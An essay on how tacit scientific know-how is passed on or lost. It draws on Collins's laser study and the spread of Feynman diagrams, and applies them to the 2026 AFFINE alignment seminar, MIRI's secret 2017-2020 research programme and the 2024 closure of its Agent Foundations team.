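An Australian group briefly mentioned an independent replication in July 1999, so contact with Moscow may not have been necessary. Still, after two decades of Russian reports, it was the only approach that had worked in time for Collins to study it.

### Whether theory travels better on paper

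Collins argued in 1974 that theoretical research, too, can't be learned entirely from what is written down, because even algebra depends on unstated rules about what one may do with an "x". But he offered the laser study as an illustration and said he did not know how to observe the equivalent process in theoretical work. He also acknowledged earlier surveys in which theorists were not conscious of getting much from informal sources.

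The historian David Kaiser found a way to study it by following a single tool. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams in 1948 for calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electromagnetic forces between particles. In this theory, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and a physicist has to add up every way in which the exchange could happen. Each extra photon multiplies a contribution by about

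$$e^2 \approx \frac{1}{137},$$

where $e$ is the electron's charge in suitable units, so in practice one can stop after a few photons. Even then the algebra is very long. A student of Werner Heisenberg's had gone just one step past the simplest approximation in the 1930s and found himself with hundreds of terms. Feynman drew one small picture for each way the exchange could happen (there are nine for two photons), and each line and junction in the picture stood for a particular factor in the formula.

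Feynman diagrams come closer to being fully codified than most theoretical tools. Freeman Dyson, a younger associate of Feynman's, published step-by-step rules for drawing them and turning them into formulas months before Feynman's own articles came out. Yet physicists struggled with the diagrams for years. Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* describes how Robert Marshak, who had attended Feynman's first presentation, had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged longer and longer letters to work out why they each got a different answer to supposedly the same calculation.

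Kaiser then identified the 114 authors who had used the diagrams between 1949 and 1954 in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Postdoctoral researchers whom Dyson had coached at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the students and colleagues they later trained, submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. Whole departments that were out of touch with this network still did not use the diagrams years after the instructions were in print. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first people Dyson had taught, advised a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody nearby could teach him the method.

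The teaching was informal. When Dyson arrived at Princeton in the autumn of 1948, the builders had not finished the new offices, so he and eleven other young theorists spent much of the term at desks in one room. He showed the others how to use the diagrams and organised joint calculations. After about two years they took jobs elsewhere and taught the method to their own students, so the group's breakup helped spread it. Members of an alignment theory group who leave to work alone have much less opportunity to teach others what they learned.

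Kaiser's figures show that contact and use went together, but not that people could not have learned without contact. The postdocs also brought problems to work on and collaborators, and a newcomer had better reasons to learn a method that colleagues were using. People who were interested in the diagrams presumably sought out those who knew them. In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), Kaiser describes the difference between users and non-users as largely a preference for one tool over another, and he rejects the idea of an impassable barrier between them. He also reports objections to the notion of tacit knowledge, including Kathryn Olesko's point that scientists had written down explicit rules for much of what historians have called tacit.

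Still, some of his cases are hard to explain by preference. Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe were experts in the same field and had worked closely together during the war. Yet in 1947 Fermi complained that he could not make sense of one of Bethe's papers, and he could follow and extend the calculation only after the two had met that summer.

The best counterexample comes from the Soviet Union, where the Cold War cut physicists off from the network. A small group there learned the diagrams with no personal contact that Kaiser could find. They became reasonably good at one way of calculating with them, but apparently did not learn from the articles what else the diagrams were good for. Physicists in touch with other users improvised far more. In *Spreading the tools of theory*, Kaiser and two co-authors describe learning from written instructions alone as "very difficult, slow, and rare". Soviet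 physicists began to use the diagrams at roughly the pace of other countries only after face-to-face workshops resumed in the mid-1950s.

Someone who studies a closed theory group's papers, such as those on tiling agents, can probably learn to prove similar theorems. But knowing where else the ideas might help is more like the improvising that the Soviet group missed.

Most of the variation that Kaiser traces in the meaning of Feynman diagrams came from personal teaching rather than from print. Mentors adapted the diagrams to the problems that interested them, and their students copied the adaptations. Kaiser says that, with practice, one can tell where a physicist trained by looking at their diagrams and calculations. Some theorists treated the drawings as pictures of real events and others as aids to memory. Students at Columbia followed Dyson's rules for translating pictures into formulas,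 while Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley all but dismissed those rules.

Feynman distrusted the most popular use of his diagrams. More than half of the diagram articles in the *Physical Review* in those years concerned nuclear particles, whose interactions are so strong that each extra exchange contributes more instead of less, so the justification for stopping after a few terms no longer applied. Feynman warned Fermi in 1951 not to believe any such calculation, but young theorists kept producing them. Learning in person therefore does not guarantee that people learn what the originator meant. Former members of a theory group who train newcomers will pass on their own versions of its ideas, and these may be quite different from each other.

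### Living and dead traditions

Samo Burja, a writer on institutions, distinguishes between living, dead and lost traditions of knowledge. He calls a tradition living if its knowledge has reached people who understand it. It is dead if its outward form survives, such as its texts, but not the full understanding of how to practise it, and lost if little or nothing survives. His examples of dead traditions are scholars who can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as he did, and monks who chant the instructions for meditation instead of meditating.

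To tell which it is, Burja recommends tracing chains of masters and apprentices and checking whether they share methods and concepts. He puts particular weight on generating principles, his term for the ways of thinking that produced the knowledge. People who lack these principles can repeat the work but cannot repair gaps in it or extend it. He warns of counterfeit understanding, in which students reproduce a teacher's statements so convincingly that the teacher does not notice anything missing. He adds that an institution can hide the loss of an ability by announcing that its purpose has changed, like a country that has forgotten how to make swords and claims that spears are now better.

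This essay is an excerpt from a draft book, and Burja chose the examples that serve as its evidence. He says that traditions overwhelmingly tend to die or become lost, but he doesn't count any. One of his few concrete cases is Kongō Gumi, a Japanese construction firm that he says has been in business since 578 and has adopted sons-in-law into the family as apprentices. The firm's survival shows that it found customers and heirs, but a company can last for centuries while its methods change completely. The Soviet theorists also don't fit his scheme neatly, since they understood one use of the diagrams well and missed others. Their tradition was partly alive, as is probably usual when people recover knowledge from documents.

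In alignment theory, a useful test of whether know-how has survived is whether anyone can extend the work. By that test, the tiling research was still alive in 2025, because Abram Demski and his colleagues proved new results and could explain why those results fell short. In the wider field, it is harder to rule out that people only seem to understand the work. Physicists find out that they have misunderstood a TEA laser when the one they built fails to fire. But if a teacher's judgement is the only check on whether a student understands why a definition of trust is inadequate, both of them may be mistaken and never find out.

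Burja also says that a living tradition does not have to be accurate, which matters when deciding what is worth saving. Chew's programme at Berkeley was extremely lively and dominated research on the strong nuclear force in the 1960s. Chew and his collaborators expected it to replace quantum field theory, the framework from which Dyson had derived the rules for the diagrams. A funder who judged programmes by their number of enthusiastic students would have backed Chew's. But in 1973 physicists found that a quantum field theory gave them a reliable way to calculate with the strong force.

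### A month of teaching alignment theory

The organisers of AFFINE, a programme for people new to alignment theory, tried to pass on this kind of know-how deliberately. From 28 April to 28 May 2026 they ran a residential seminar at Hostačov, in the countryside near Prague. The call for applications offered 30 free places, and about thirty people took part, most of them with some scientific or technical background. The organisers wanted participants to spend the month learning and explaining, and did not ask them for new research. Participants were to read about a topic, discuss it, and then teach it to someone else, preferably one to one. The mentors, some of whom took part remotely, included Demski, whose team at MIRI had closed two years before.

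The organisers relied on peer teaching partly because there were too few good mentors, and partly because they thought ordinary mentoring would not encourage the independence they wanted. They built an app where participants could list the topics they were willing to explain. Much of the learning happened at whiteboards in the common rooms.

The organisers had difficulty stopping participants from producing things. They found that participants still expected to be judged on output and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. According to one participant, the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through to say that there was far too much attention to presentable results. The organisers came to think that they should have stated the aim at the outset and that they had scheduled too many activities. They intend to leave more time for standing at whiteboards at the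 next seminar, which may be at the end of this year.

In some ways this resembles Dyson's crowded office at Princeton, where young theorists also learned by explaining things to each other. But they stayed for about two years, and they learned the diagrams by calculating with them. Karplus and Kroll, two of Dyson's colleagues there, used the diagrams to compute how strongly a magnetic field acts on an electron. Their answer agreed very closely with experiment, so they knew they had understood the method.

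Collins's finding about intermediaries also suggests a limit to peer teaching. His interviewees could not learn to build a laser from someone who had the details but had not built one, and a participant who explains a topic they learned last week is in much the same position as that intermediary. This probably does little harm when the topic is a proof, because the listener can check each step. It matters more for judgements, such as which simplifying assumptions are safe to make, because people seem to acquire these by doing research and making mistakes.

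A month after the seminar, the organisers surveyed participants. On scales of one to ten, the average score for willingness to recommend it was 9.1. Participants rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in contact with 7.3 people from the seminar. The organisers said that these numbers did not matter and that staring at them was a way to fool yourself.

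They were right to be wary, because satisfaction is weak evidence of transfer. A participant can report that the seminar greatly changed their picture of the problem even if the new picture is no closer to what Demski, for example, thinks. People with counterfeit understanding would also give high scores, because they don't know what they are missing. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the same people would have learned in a month of reading at home. The number of continuing contacts is more informative than the ratings, because so much depended on personal links in the laser and diagram studies, though contact only makes transfer possible.

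The organisers could measure transfer more directly by giving participants a draft definition that a mentor knows to be flawed, then checking whether they find the flaw and whether their reasons match the mentor's. They could run this test before and after the seminar, and also give it to applicants they had turned away. Over several years, someone could also do what Kaiser did and check whose work the participants cite, thank and extend. It is too early for that, since the seminar ended a little over four months ago.

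### Whether alignment researchers build on each other

All of this assumes that newcomers want to learn an existing approach. Nate Soares, a long-time leader of MIRI, has argued that alignment researchers "don't stack", meaning that adding skilled people does not speed up existing work much because each capable newcomer pursues a new direction.

If Soares is right, losing a researcher hardly slows other people's projects, since they were not relying on that person. But the researcher's own line of work probably stops, because nobody else knows it well enough to continue it. Hiring a talented replacement would not help much, as the replacement would start something different. Continuing it would take people who are content to develop someone else's idea, and a programme that emphasises independence, as AFFINE does, may not attract or produce many of them.

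The history of quantum electrodynamics gives one reason to doubt that this is permanent. In 1948 that field also had several leading figures with separate methods. Feynman had his diagrams, Julian Schwinger had an algebraic approach, and Tomonaga Sin-itiro, in Japan, had a method very similar to Schwinger's. Dyson spent long periods talking to both Feynman and Schwinger and then proved that all three methods were mathematically equivalent, after which many other people could build on them. Perhaps alignment researchers seem not to build on one another's work because nobody has yet done for them what Dyson did. However, the three methods Dyson connected were answers to the same question, and experiments could confirm the answers to several decimal places. Alignment theorists disagree about what the question is, and a proof of equivalence would not settle that disagreement.

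The claim is probably also due in part to which researchers people notice. Researchers become well known for starting new lines of work, so a list of the leading figures in alignment will naturally include people whose work goes in different directions. Those who spent years improving someone else's idea are less likely to be on it. William Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that mathematicians avoid a subject when there seems to be little credit left in it, and alignment researchers may start their own lines of work for the same reason.

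Stacking has happened in agent foundations as well. Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* together, and the 2025 work on trust builds on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling problem. These people all worked at MIRI or closely with it. These cases are too few to establish much, but they fit the pattern in physics, where people mostly took up each other's methods after spending time together in person. Soares's claim may hold fairly well between groups and much less well within them. If so, when a theory group closes, helping two or three of its members keep working together could preserve more of its approach than finding each of them a separate post.

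## MIRI's secret research programme of 2017 to 2020

The laser-builders and Feynman's early followers could read the published papers and talk to the people who wrote them, but outsiders could do neither for MIRI's largest research effort of the late 2010s. MIRI kept the results private and shared little of the work with visitors. It planned to explain the work once the ideas were mature, but they never reached that point. In December 2020 MIRI's leaders reported that the project had "largely failed", and most of what its researchers had learned stayed with them.

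### The new directions

In 2017, MIRI began exploring new lines of research while continuing with agent foundations, as it explained in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. The ideas came from Eliezer Yudkowsky; Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director; and Benya Fallenstein, a researcher who had started on a predecessor of the work in about 2015. The new projects relied much more on hands-on programming, and MIRI began recruiting software engineers. One of its hires was Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer.

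The fullest public description came from Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*. He named three themes:

- finding new low-level foundations for optimization, transparent and alignable by design, as an alternative to machine learning based on gradient descent
- working out which parts of thinking could be transparent as thinking, without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI
- experimenting with some alignment problems that were deeper than those people had previously studied in software

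Gradient descent is how developers train nearly all current AI systems. A neural network contains a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, and a formula $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on its training task. Training repeats the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

which moves the numbers a little in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Nothing in this rule favours numbers whose meaning a person could read off afterwards. Soares also worried that a system trained this way could end up pursuing something other than what its developers had scored it on. He compared this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who want ice cream and use birth control.

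Soares hoped for a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent but much easier to align. It did not have to match existing methods in speed or efficiency, and he did not expect it to sort pictures of cats soon. His team wrote much of its code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that classifies expressions by kind. They measured progress by "deconfusion", which to Soares meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He acknowledged that people would have to judge this mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

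Outsiders learned little else about the content. They did not learn what any of the programs did, how many people worked on them, or what result would have led MIRI to stop.

Soares did mention one specific result, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem that he had stumbled on while working on the new directions. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but MIRI does not appear to have released it. Readers of the 2025 paper by Abram Demski and his colleagues therefore can't tell whether Soares had already got further, or whether his solution, like one of the 2025 theorems, satisfies the definition of tiling without addressing the real difficulty.

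### The reasons for secrecy

In the same post, Soares announced the nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which MIRI would release most results only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to MIRI's research overall. Agent foundations researchers still continued to publish some of their work.

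Soares's main safety argument was that nobody could tell in advance whether an insight about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. He illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 comes out as something between 2 and 3. This guarantees that errors stay within known limits but speeds nothing up, so he thought MIRI should publish results of this kind as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning, even though someone can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Publishing results of that kind might bring dangerous AI closer. Soares thought it could take years to find out which kind a result was, and he wanted to hold results back in the meantime.

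He also thought the policy would help people think. MIRI's researchers knew their ideas might have dangerous uses, and many shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked through. At closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, researchers could tell a colleague an idea first and worry about its safety only if they wanted to publish it.

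The remaining reasons were about the time it takes to write for outsiders. Soares thought few outsiders benefited, since people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why MIRI was doing the work. He compared MIRI's current research to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which ran to hundreds of pages. Most scientists were better off waiting until James Clerk Maxwell condensed Faraday's intuitions into a few equations.

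Some of these reasons are in tension. If MIRI's ideas were too confused to be useful to other researchers, they were also unlikely to help those researchers build dangerous AI. Soares could reply that an idea that is useless today might lead to something useful in five or ten years. That reply is consistent, but it means one can hardly ever show that an idea is safe to publish.

The comparison with Faraday also has a problem. Maxwell could condense Faraday's work because he could read it, but under MIRI's policy only someone inside MIRI could have done the same for its research.

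Soares expected the secrecy policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, help outside researchers, get feedback from them and raise money. He also expected keeping secrets to take effort. He thought these drawbacks would be substantial, but that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall. He did not list the possible loss of the work if the project failed, probably because he did not expect it to fail. He wrote that none of the people involved thought this research would die soon.

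The policy made that loss likely. MIRI would release a result if someone could name a specific safety benefit, which is hard to do for an approach that did not work. If an abandoned idea seemed dangerous, it probably still does, so there is still a reason to keep it secret after people stop expecting it to help. Explaining an idea to strangers also forces its authors to fill in the steps they take for granted. Soares said that writing the paper on logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, had made its authors less confused. A secret project can skip this work, leaving code and notes that mainly the people who wrote them can understand. When the project ends, those people take up other work, and outsiders don't know enough to ask them good questions.

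### Secrecy inside MIRI

Some of the thinking behind the policy went beyond what to publish. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document from the same period, grades how well advanced AI projects are run. A project earns a "token" grade for secrecy if its members merely accept that some colleagues want to keep ideas from outsiders.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she and others were told not to ask each other what they were working on, since a colleague on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could put people doing similar work in touch. She wrote this years later, and she left before Soares announced the policy, so the rule may have changed. The rule fits poorly with his hope that researchers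 would share ideas freely with one another. If it lasted, some of MIRI's staff knew little more about the programme than outsiders did, and fewer people could have preserved its know-how than the size of the staff suggests.

Even people MIRI hired for their programming skill did not necessarily work on the central problem. Kmett described himself as working "around the edges", looking for obstacles in the surrounding research that he could clear. He later became head of software at Groq, an AI hardware company.

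### What outsiders made of the policy

Commenters in *On MIRI's New Research Directions*, an online discussion of the announcement, were fairly sympathetic. One thought the policy made sense for a group that wanted only to make research progress, but was a very bad way to build a field. Another compared it to biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so could give attackers ideas.

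People who hoped to do similar research had the most to lose. One commenter pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its existing work, and suggested that MIRI post rough scraps once its researchers were confident the scraps were safe to publish. Another, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals, expected to be frustrated at duplicating insights MIRI already had. Soares had said he was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers.

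Someone else, an informed reader using the announcement, tried to work out what the programme was but could not derive even one definite technical proposal. They guessed at a system made of small, reusable units, each about the size of a human thought and with few connections between them. But they doubted that people could understand a version trained to recognise cats, and said they did not really know what "designed for transparency and alignability" meant in practice.

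A reader can still check a published argument ten years later, but nobody will be able to check MIRI's secret work unless MIRI releases it. Some of its defenders thought that MIRI lost little outside scrutiny through secrecy, because there had never been much, and this is a fair point about 2018. Most academics had ignored MIRI's work when it was public, and the few outsiders who engaged closely had mostly said that they did not see why it would succeed, without showing that it would fail.

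### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach. Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about, an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed". In its newsletter, MIRI said more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

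Soares used "failure" to mean that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main effort. This was partly because it was going too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He reported no proof that the approach could not work. A team that expected to have 40 years might have continued despite the same results.

He was also uncertain why it had failed. He gave three possible causes:

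- MIRI had implemented the ideas badly.
- The problem was inherently difficult.
- The underlying theory was flawed.

Another team should draw a different lesson from each explanation. If MIRI's execution was at fault, the ideas are still worth trying. If the problem is just hard, they are worth trying only with much more time or many more people. If the theory is flawed, they are not worth trying. Soares could not decide between these explanations, so a technical write-up might not have settled the question, but it would have let other people form a view. Someone who could see the programs and where each attempt got stuck might have recognised a mistake that MIRI's researchers had missed.

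Some of the programme's staff left MIRI because it was moving away from work that suited them. Others moved to different experiments, and others tried to rescue the 2017 research. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it. MIRI continued to support the work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, and a former operations worker for one of its teams later said that the team had been running continuously since 2017. Some of the know-how therefore probably survived after the announcement, although outsiders know no more about the rescue attempt than about the original project.

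MIRI's papers from 2017 to 2020 mostly covered side projects and are a poor guide to what its researchers were doing. MIRI warned in the 2020 statement that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole. It named two lines of work as its most interesting public research that year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which models reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

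### Did secrecy slow the work?

After his team closed, Demski wrote that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he said that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slows it down significantly, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how the secret work would ever affect the world. The idea was always that something would happen if MIRI came up with something sufficiently good, but it was unclear to him what would happen. He still thinks that some research should be secret, mainly work on dangerous AI capabilities.

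MIRI's leaders had their own evidence, which was also informal. They cited the closed retreats and their experience in 2020, when the pandemic led many of the researchers to live and work together in quiet rural areas. MIRI reported that research there felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on the questions that mattered most. The biggest resulting change of direction was the decision to move away from the 2017 programme.

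Both sides could be right, because they are describing different kinds of feedback. People who live together can quickly tell each other that an experiment has not worked, but an outsider is more likely to notice an assumption they all share. MIRI's leaders took about three years to lose hope in the programme, and nobody knows whether outside criticism would have shortened that. Outsiders might have spotted a flaw in the theory early, or they might have taken up the researchers' time with the misunderstandings Soares complained about.

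The strongest argument against the policy is one critic's point that, for some areas of research, nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried, so nobody could double-check its conclusions or learn from its mistakes. MIRI's staff did write about their general mistakes in running research, but the critic thought this was of limited use without the technical details. Other researchers must either take MIRI's word that an approach is hopeless or risk repeating it. Repeating it would be less wasteful if MIRI had failed because of poor execution, but they have no way to find out whether it did.

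### The research push of 2020 and 2021

MIRI seems to have made another large attempt at about the time it gave up on the first. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion described "the research push of 2020/2021" as an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea that had a chance of being amazing. The employee thought it was absolutely the right bet but had resulted in essentially nothing.

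It is unclear how this relates to the 2017 programme. It might have been one of the new approaches MIRI was looking for at the end of 2020, or the last stage of the 2017 programme if the dates are approximate. Thomas Kwa has written about working with Soares, but on later research.

The employee called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" by comparison, because it had produced good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This may well be true, but the secret programme had less chance of earning such praise, because people can't build on ideas they haven't heard of.

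As of October 2026, neither MIRI nor any of its former staff appears to have published a technical account of either effort. An obscure one may exist, but there is no well-known document from which a competent outsider could learn what the researchers built and why it did not work. The employee drew general lessons that could apply to almost any organisation, such as that projects succeed only when somebody with a clear vision owns them, and that smaller and clearer projects work out more often.

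Soares's reasoning suggests that the case for keeping the details secret has weakened. He wrote in 2018 that secrecy mattered less if advanced AI was near, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AI of roughly human ability was nine years away. But AI systems now help with research, so other people might be able to develop an abandoned idea faster than in 2018.

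MIRI could also report, without revealing any ideas, how long the work took and how many attempts it involved, as Harry Collins wanted physicists to do. In the fundraiser discussion, one commenter suggested that if MIRI thought a project too dangerous to describe, it could still give the number of hours spent, the general type of project, and whether anyone was still working on it. The employee replied that MIRI left out such lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, not because it feared helping AI developers. The employee added that MIRI was mainly asking for money from donors who were comfortable with that.

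## The end of MIRI's Agent Foundations team

MIRI's Agent Foundations team kept publishing some of its work while the rest of the organisation kept its results private. When the team closed in June 2024, its papers stayed online, but most of its unwritten knowledge left with its members. How much of that knowledge survived depended on whether they continued working on the same problems, and whether they did so together.

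### The decision

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until an engineering-heavy programme displaced it in 2017. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and, as MIRI put it, "sponsored" it, so its future depended heavily on whether they still believed in the work. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that the team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and that it had made no effort to expand it. With no new people joining for years, the team had no juniors learning its ways of thinking, so MIRI had limited the spread of the team's know-how well before closing it.

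The January update gave little warning of the closure. MIRI had made policy and communications its top priorities and doubted that technical research would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development, but it said it was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* still mentioned support for various technical research programmes. MIRI then announced that the team would leave at the end of June, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough.

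MIRI could have paid a few theorists for a while longer. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. Earlier in the year, however, it had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending, its usual minimum. It was also about to hire for policy and communications without knowing whether the donors who had supported its alignment research would fund that work.

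MIRI's leaders considered at least two alternatives. One was to give the team a new focus. They did not say what that focus would have been, but staff member Lisa Thiergart had described one possibility in a dissenting footnote to the January update. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that the organization could use its agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators, such as safety standards. A new focus would have kept the team together but changed the questions it worked on.

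The other alternative was fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives donations for an independent project and handles its administration. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a small research group. The team would have raised donations earmarked for its own work, so MIRI's leaders could have hosted it even if they had no hope for the research. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense", without explaining why it turned this option down.

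### Whether to keep the work going

Some people who followed MIRI found the decision hard to reconcile with its new strategy. One commenter asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause in AI development, would not support research on the problems people would need to solve during the pause.

Another footnote to the January update may give part of the answer. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted. The commenter had anticipated this view and argued that one would presumably still want to give those people as much earlier work as possible.

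Another observer drafted an open letter against the decision but never published it. The observer argued that the research might be critical and that the team should be ready for a period in which AI systems could help with it. If AI systems can speed up the research within a few years, keeping the researchers active matters more than how well they wrote down what they knew, because someone has to judge whether a machine's proof addresses the real problem. The written record would matter more if enhanced humans took up alignment decades from now, when most of the team will have retired.

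There is some evidence that AI is already helping. In its account of the 2026 seminar, AFFINE quoted Abram Demski as saying that Claude 4.8 was past "some sort of tipping point" for him, in that he could keep making progress. The organisers expect AI to improve fastest on well-specified problems, so that progress will come to depend on people who know which questions to ask. They have an interest in this being true because they train such people, but it fits what Demski and his colleagues wrote about their own theorems, which was that the proofs were easier than saying what the proofs should establish.

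Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He considered the team net positive, but said MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves.

Not everyone accepted that slow progress justified the pessimism. A commenter on the January update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar basic assumptions. In the nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, because they took absolute rest for granted, and progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that assumption. This argument gives only limited support to MIRI's own team, since the commenter mostly wanted more people with different assumptions, and the team shared many of MIRI's.

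The person who had drafted the open letter changed their mind after talking to the team, and came to think that a separate institution would be healthier than a place inside an organisation that was not hopeful about the work. The team could then raise its own money, manage itself and choose its own agenda. Someone else added that donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics might fund a separate group. Both arguments depended on a separate institution finding donors.

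### Looking for a new home

Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, when he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He said that the decision process had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant applications and job hunting had then taken more. So the team's work had slowed before it officially ended. He had secured no funding. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work, so he set up a page where readers could pay him monthly. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to make up a salary, and others urged him to add more expensive tiers. He did, and someone promptly signed up for $500 a month.

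Meanwhile, the person who wrote the unpublished letter was trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship for the former members and advising them on forming an organisation. The sponsorship looked likely to work for most of them, but they had not settled on a leader or an agenda. Another participant in the discussion doubted that they should try, and thought they should start with an umbrella organisation for individual researchers and adopt a common agenda only if their explorations happened to converge. The organiser mostly agreed.

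Separate agendas and a shared agenda both put unwritten knowledge at risk. Researchers who each follow their own agenda have less reason to explain half-formed ideas to one another, and can drift apart. But a shared agenda chosen mainly to attract a funder might have pushed some of the team away from the research they knew best.

AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, served as an umbrella for several former MIRI researchers. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on their behalf and received relatively little. A copy of the fund's list on Longterm Wiki shows a 2025 grant of $79,000 to AFFINE for a project called Algorithm Design. That would hardly pay one researcher for a year, and the entry does not show whether any of it went to people from MIRI. Former members went back to applying separately. The mentoring programme MATS has listed Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE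 on one page and as independent on another, which suggests the arrangement was loose.

AFFINE later turned to teaching, including the 2026 seminar. In a funding request after the seminar, AFFINE said that in the long term it would like to build a hub that creates and supports research organisations. The organisers asked for enough to pay themselves minimum wage for two months.

### What the former members published

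The research continued without an institutional home. In spring 2025, Demski ran a project on trust through AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that matches volunteers with research leaders. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he had four mentees, two of whom, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors on *Understanding Trust*. He had already drafted the paper in 2024, and the project both drew on it and contributed to it. The weekly meetings continued after the project ended, and anyone interested could ask to join. He recorded most of the meetings, intending to publish videos explaining the agenda, but admitted that he had been bad at that part.

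According to MATS, he plans to model trust with logical induction, MIRI's theory of mathematical uncertainty. One reasoner stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and a second stands for AI progress, and the question is when the first should trust the second. This combines two older pieces of MIRI theory, so the tiling agents line has continued here.

Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, who also did agent foundations research at MIRI, wrote *Factored space models* with four co-authors. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists the paper alongside related work on concepts. It extends ideas Garrabrant had developed at MIRI and concerns cause and effect between levels of description, such as individual molecules and temperature.

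Eisenstat's main publication since then presents a theory of concepts called condensation. Demski promoted it in *Condensation*, a 2025 review, noting that its goals resemble those of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. His follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, explains the name. Compression squeezes all the information together, while condensation also saves space but sorts the information into separate droplets, so a person can answer a typical question by looking at only a few.

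A survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation*, apparently by Eisenstat himself, gives an example with dice. Suppose each die in a set has its own unknown bias, and you see many numbers, each the sum of two rolls of different dice. A good way to organise these numbers is to work out the hidden biases. Now suppose that two people organise the same data separately, and call their hidden variables $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ and $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$. In the strongest version of the theory's main result, if both have done it well enough, and no two variables bear on nearly the same observations, the two sets match up. After renumbering, roughly,

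$$H(Y_j \mid Z_j) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(Z_j \mid Y_j) \approx 0,$$

where $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $A$ once you know $B$. So each person's concept nearly determines the other's. If this held for realistic data, a person and an AI could have good reason to expect that they divide up the world in the same way.

It does not yet hold that widely. The survey considers a random walk, in which a value moves up or down by one at each step. Two people could summarise the walk by recording its value at different checkpoints. Their records do not match one to one, but a few checkpoints in one record nearly determine each checkpoint in the other. The survey leaves open whether a better match is possible. It also says that its author has defined a central notion, "almost perfect condensation", somewhat differently in different places, and that no good reference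 for it exists yet. It encourages anyone working seriously on the problems to get in touch. Some of the theory still exists mainly in its inventor's head, and much of the team's know-how was likewise in its members' heads in 2024.

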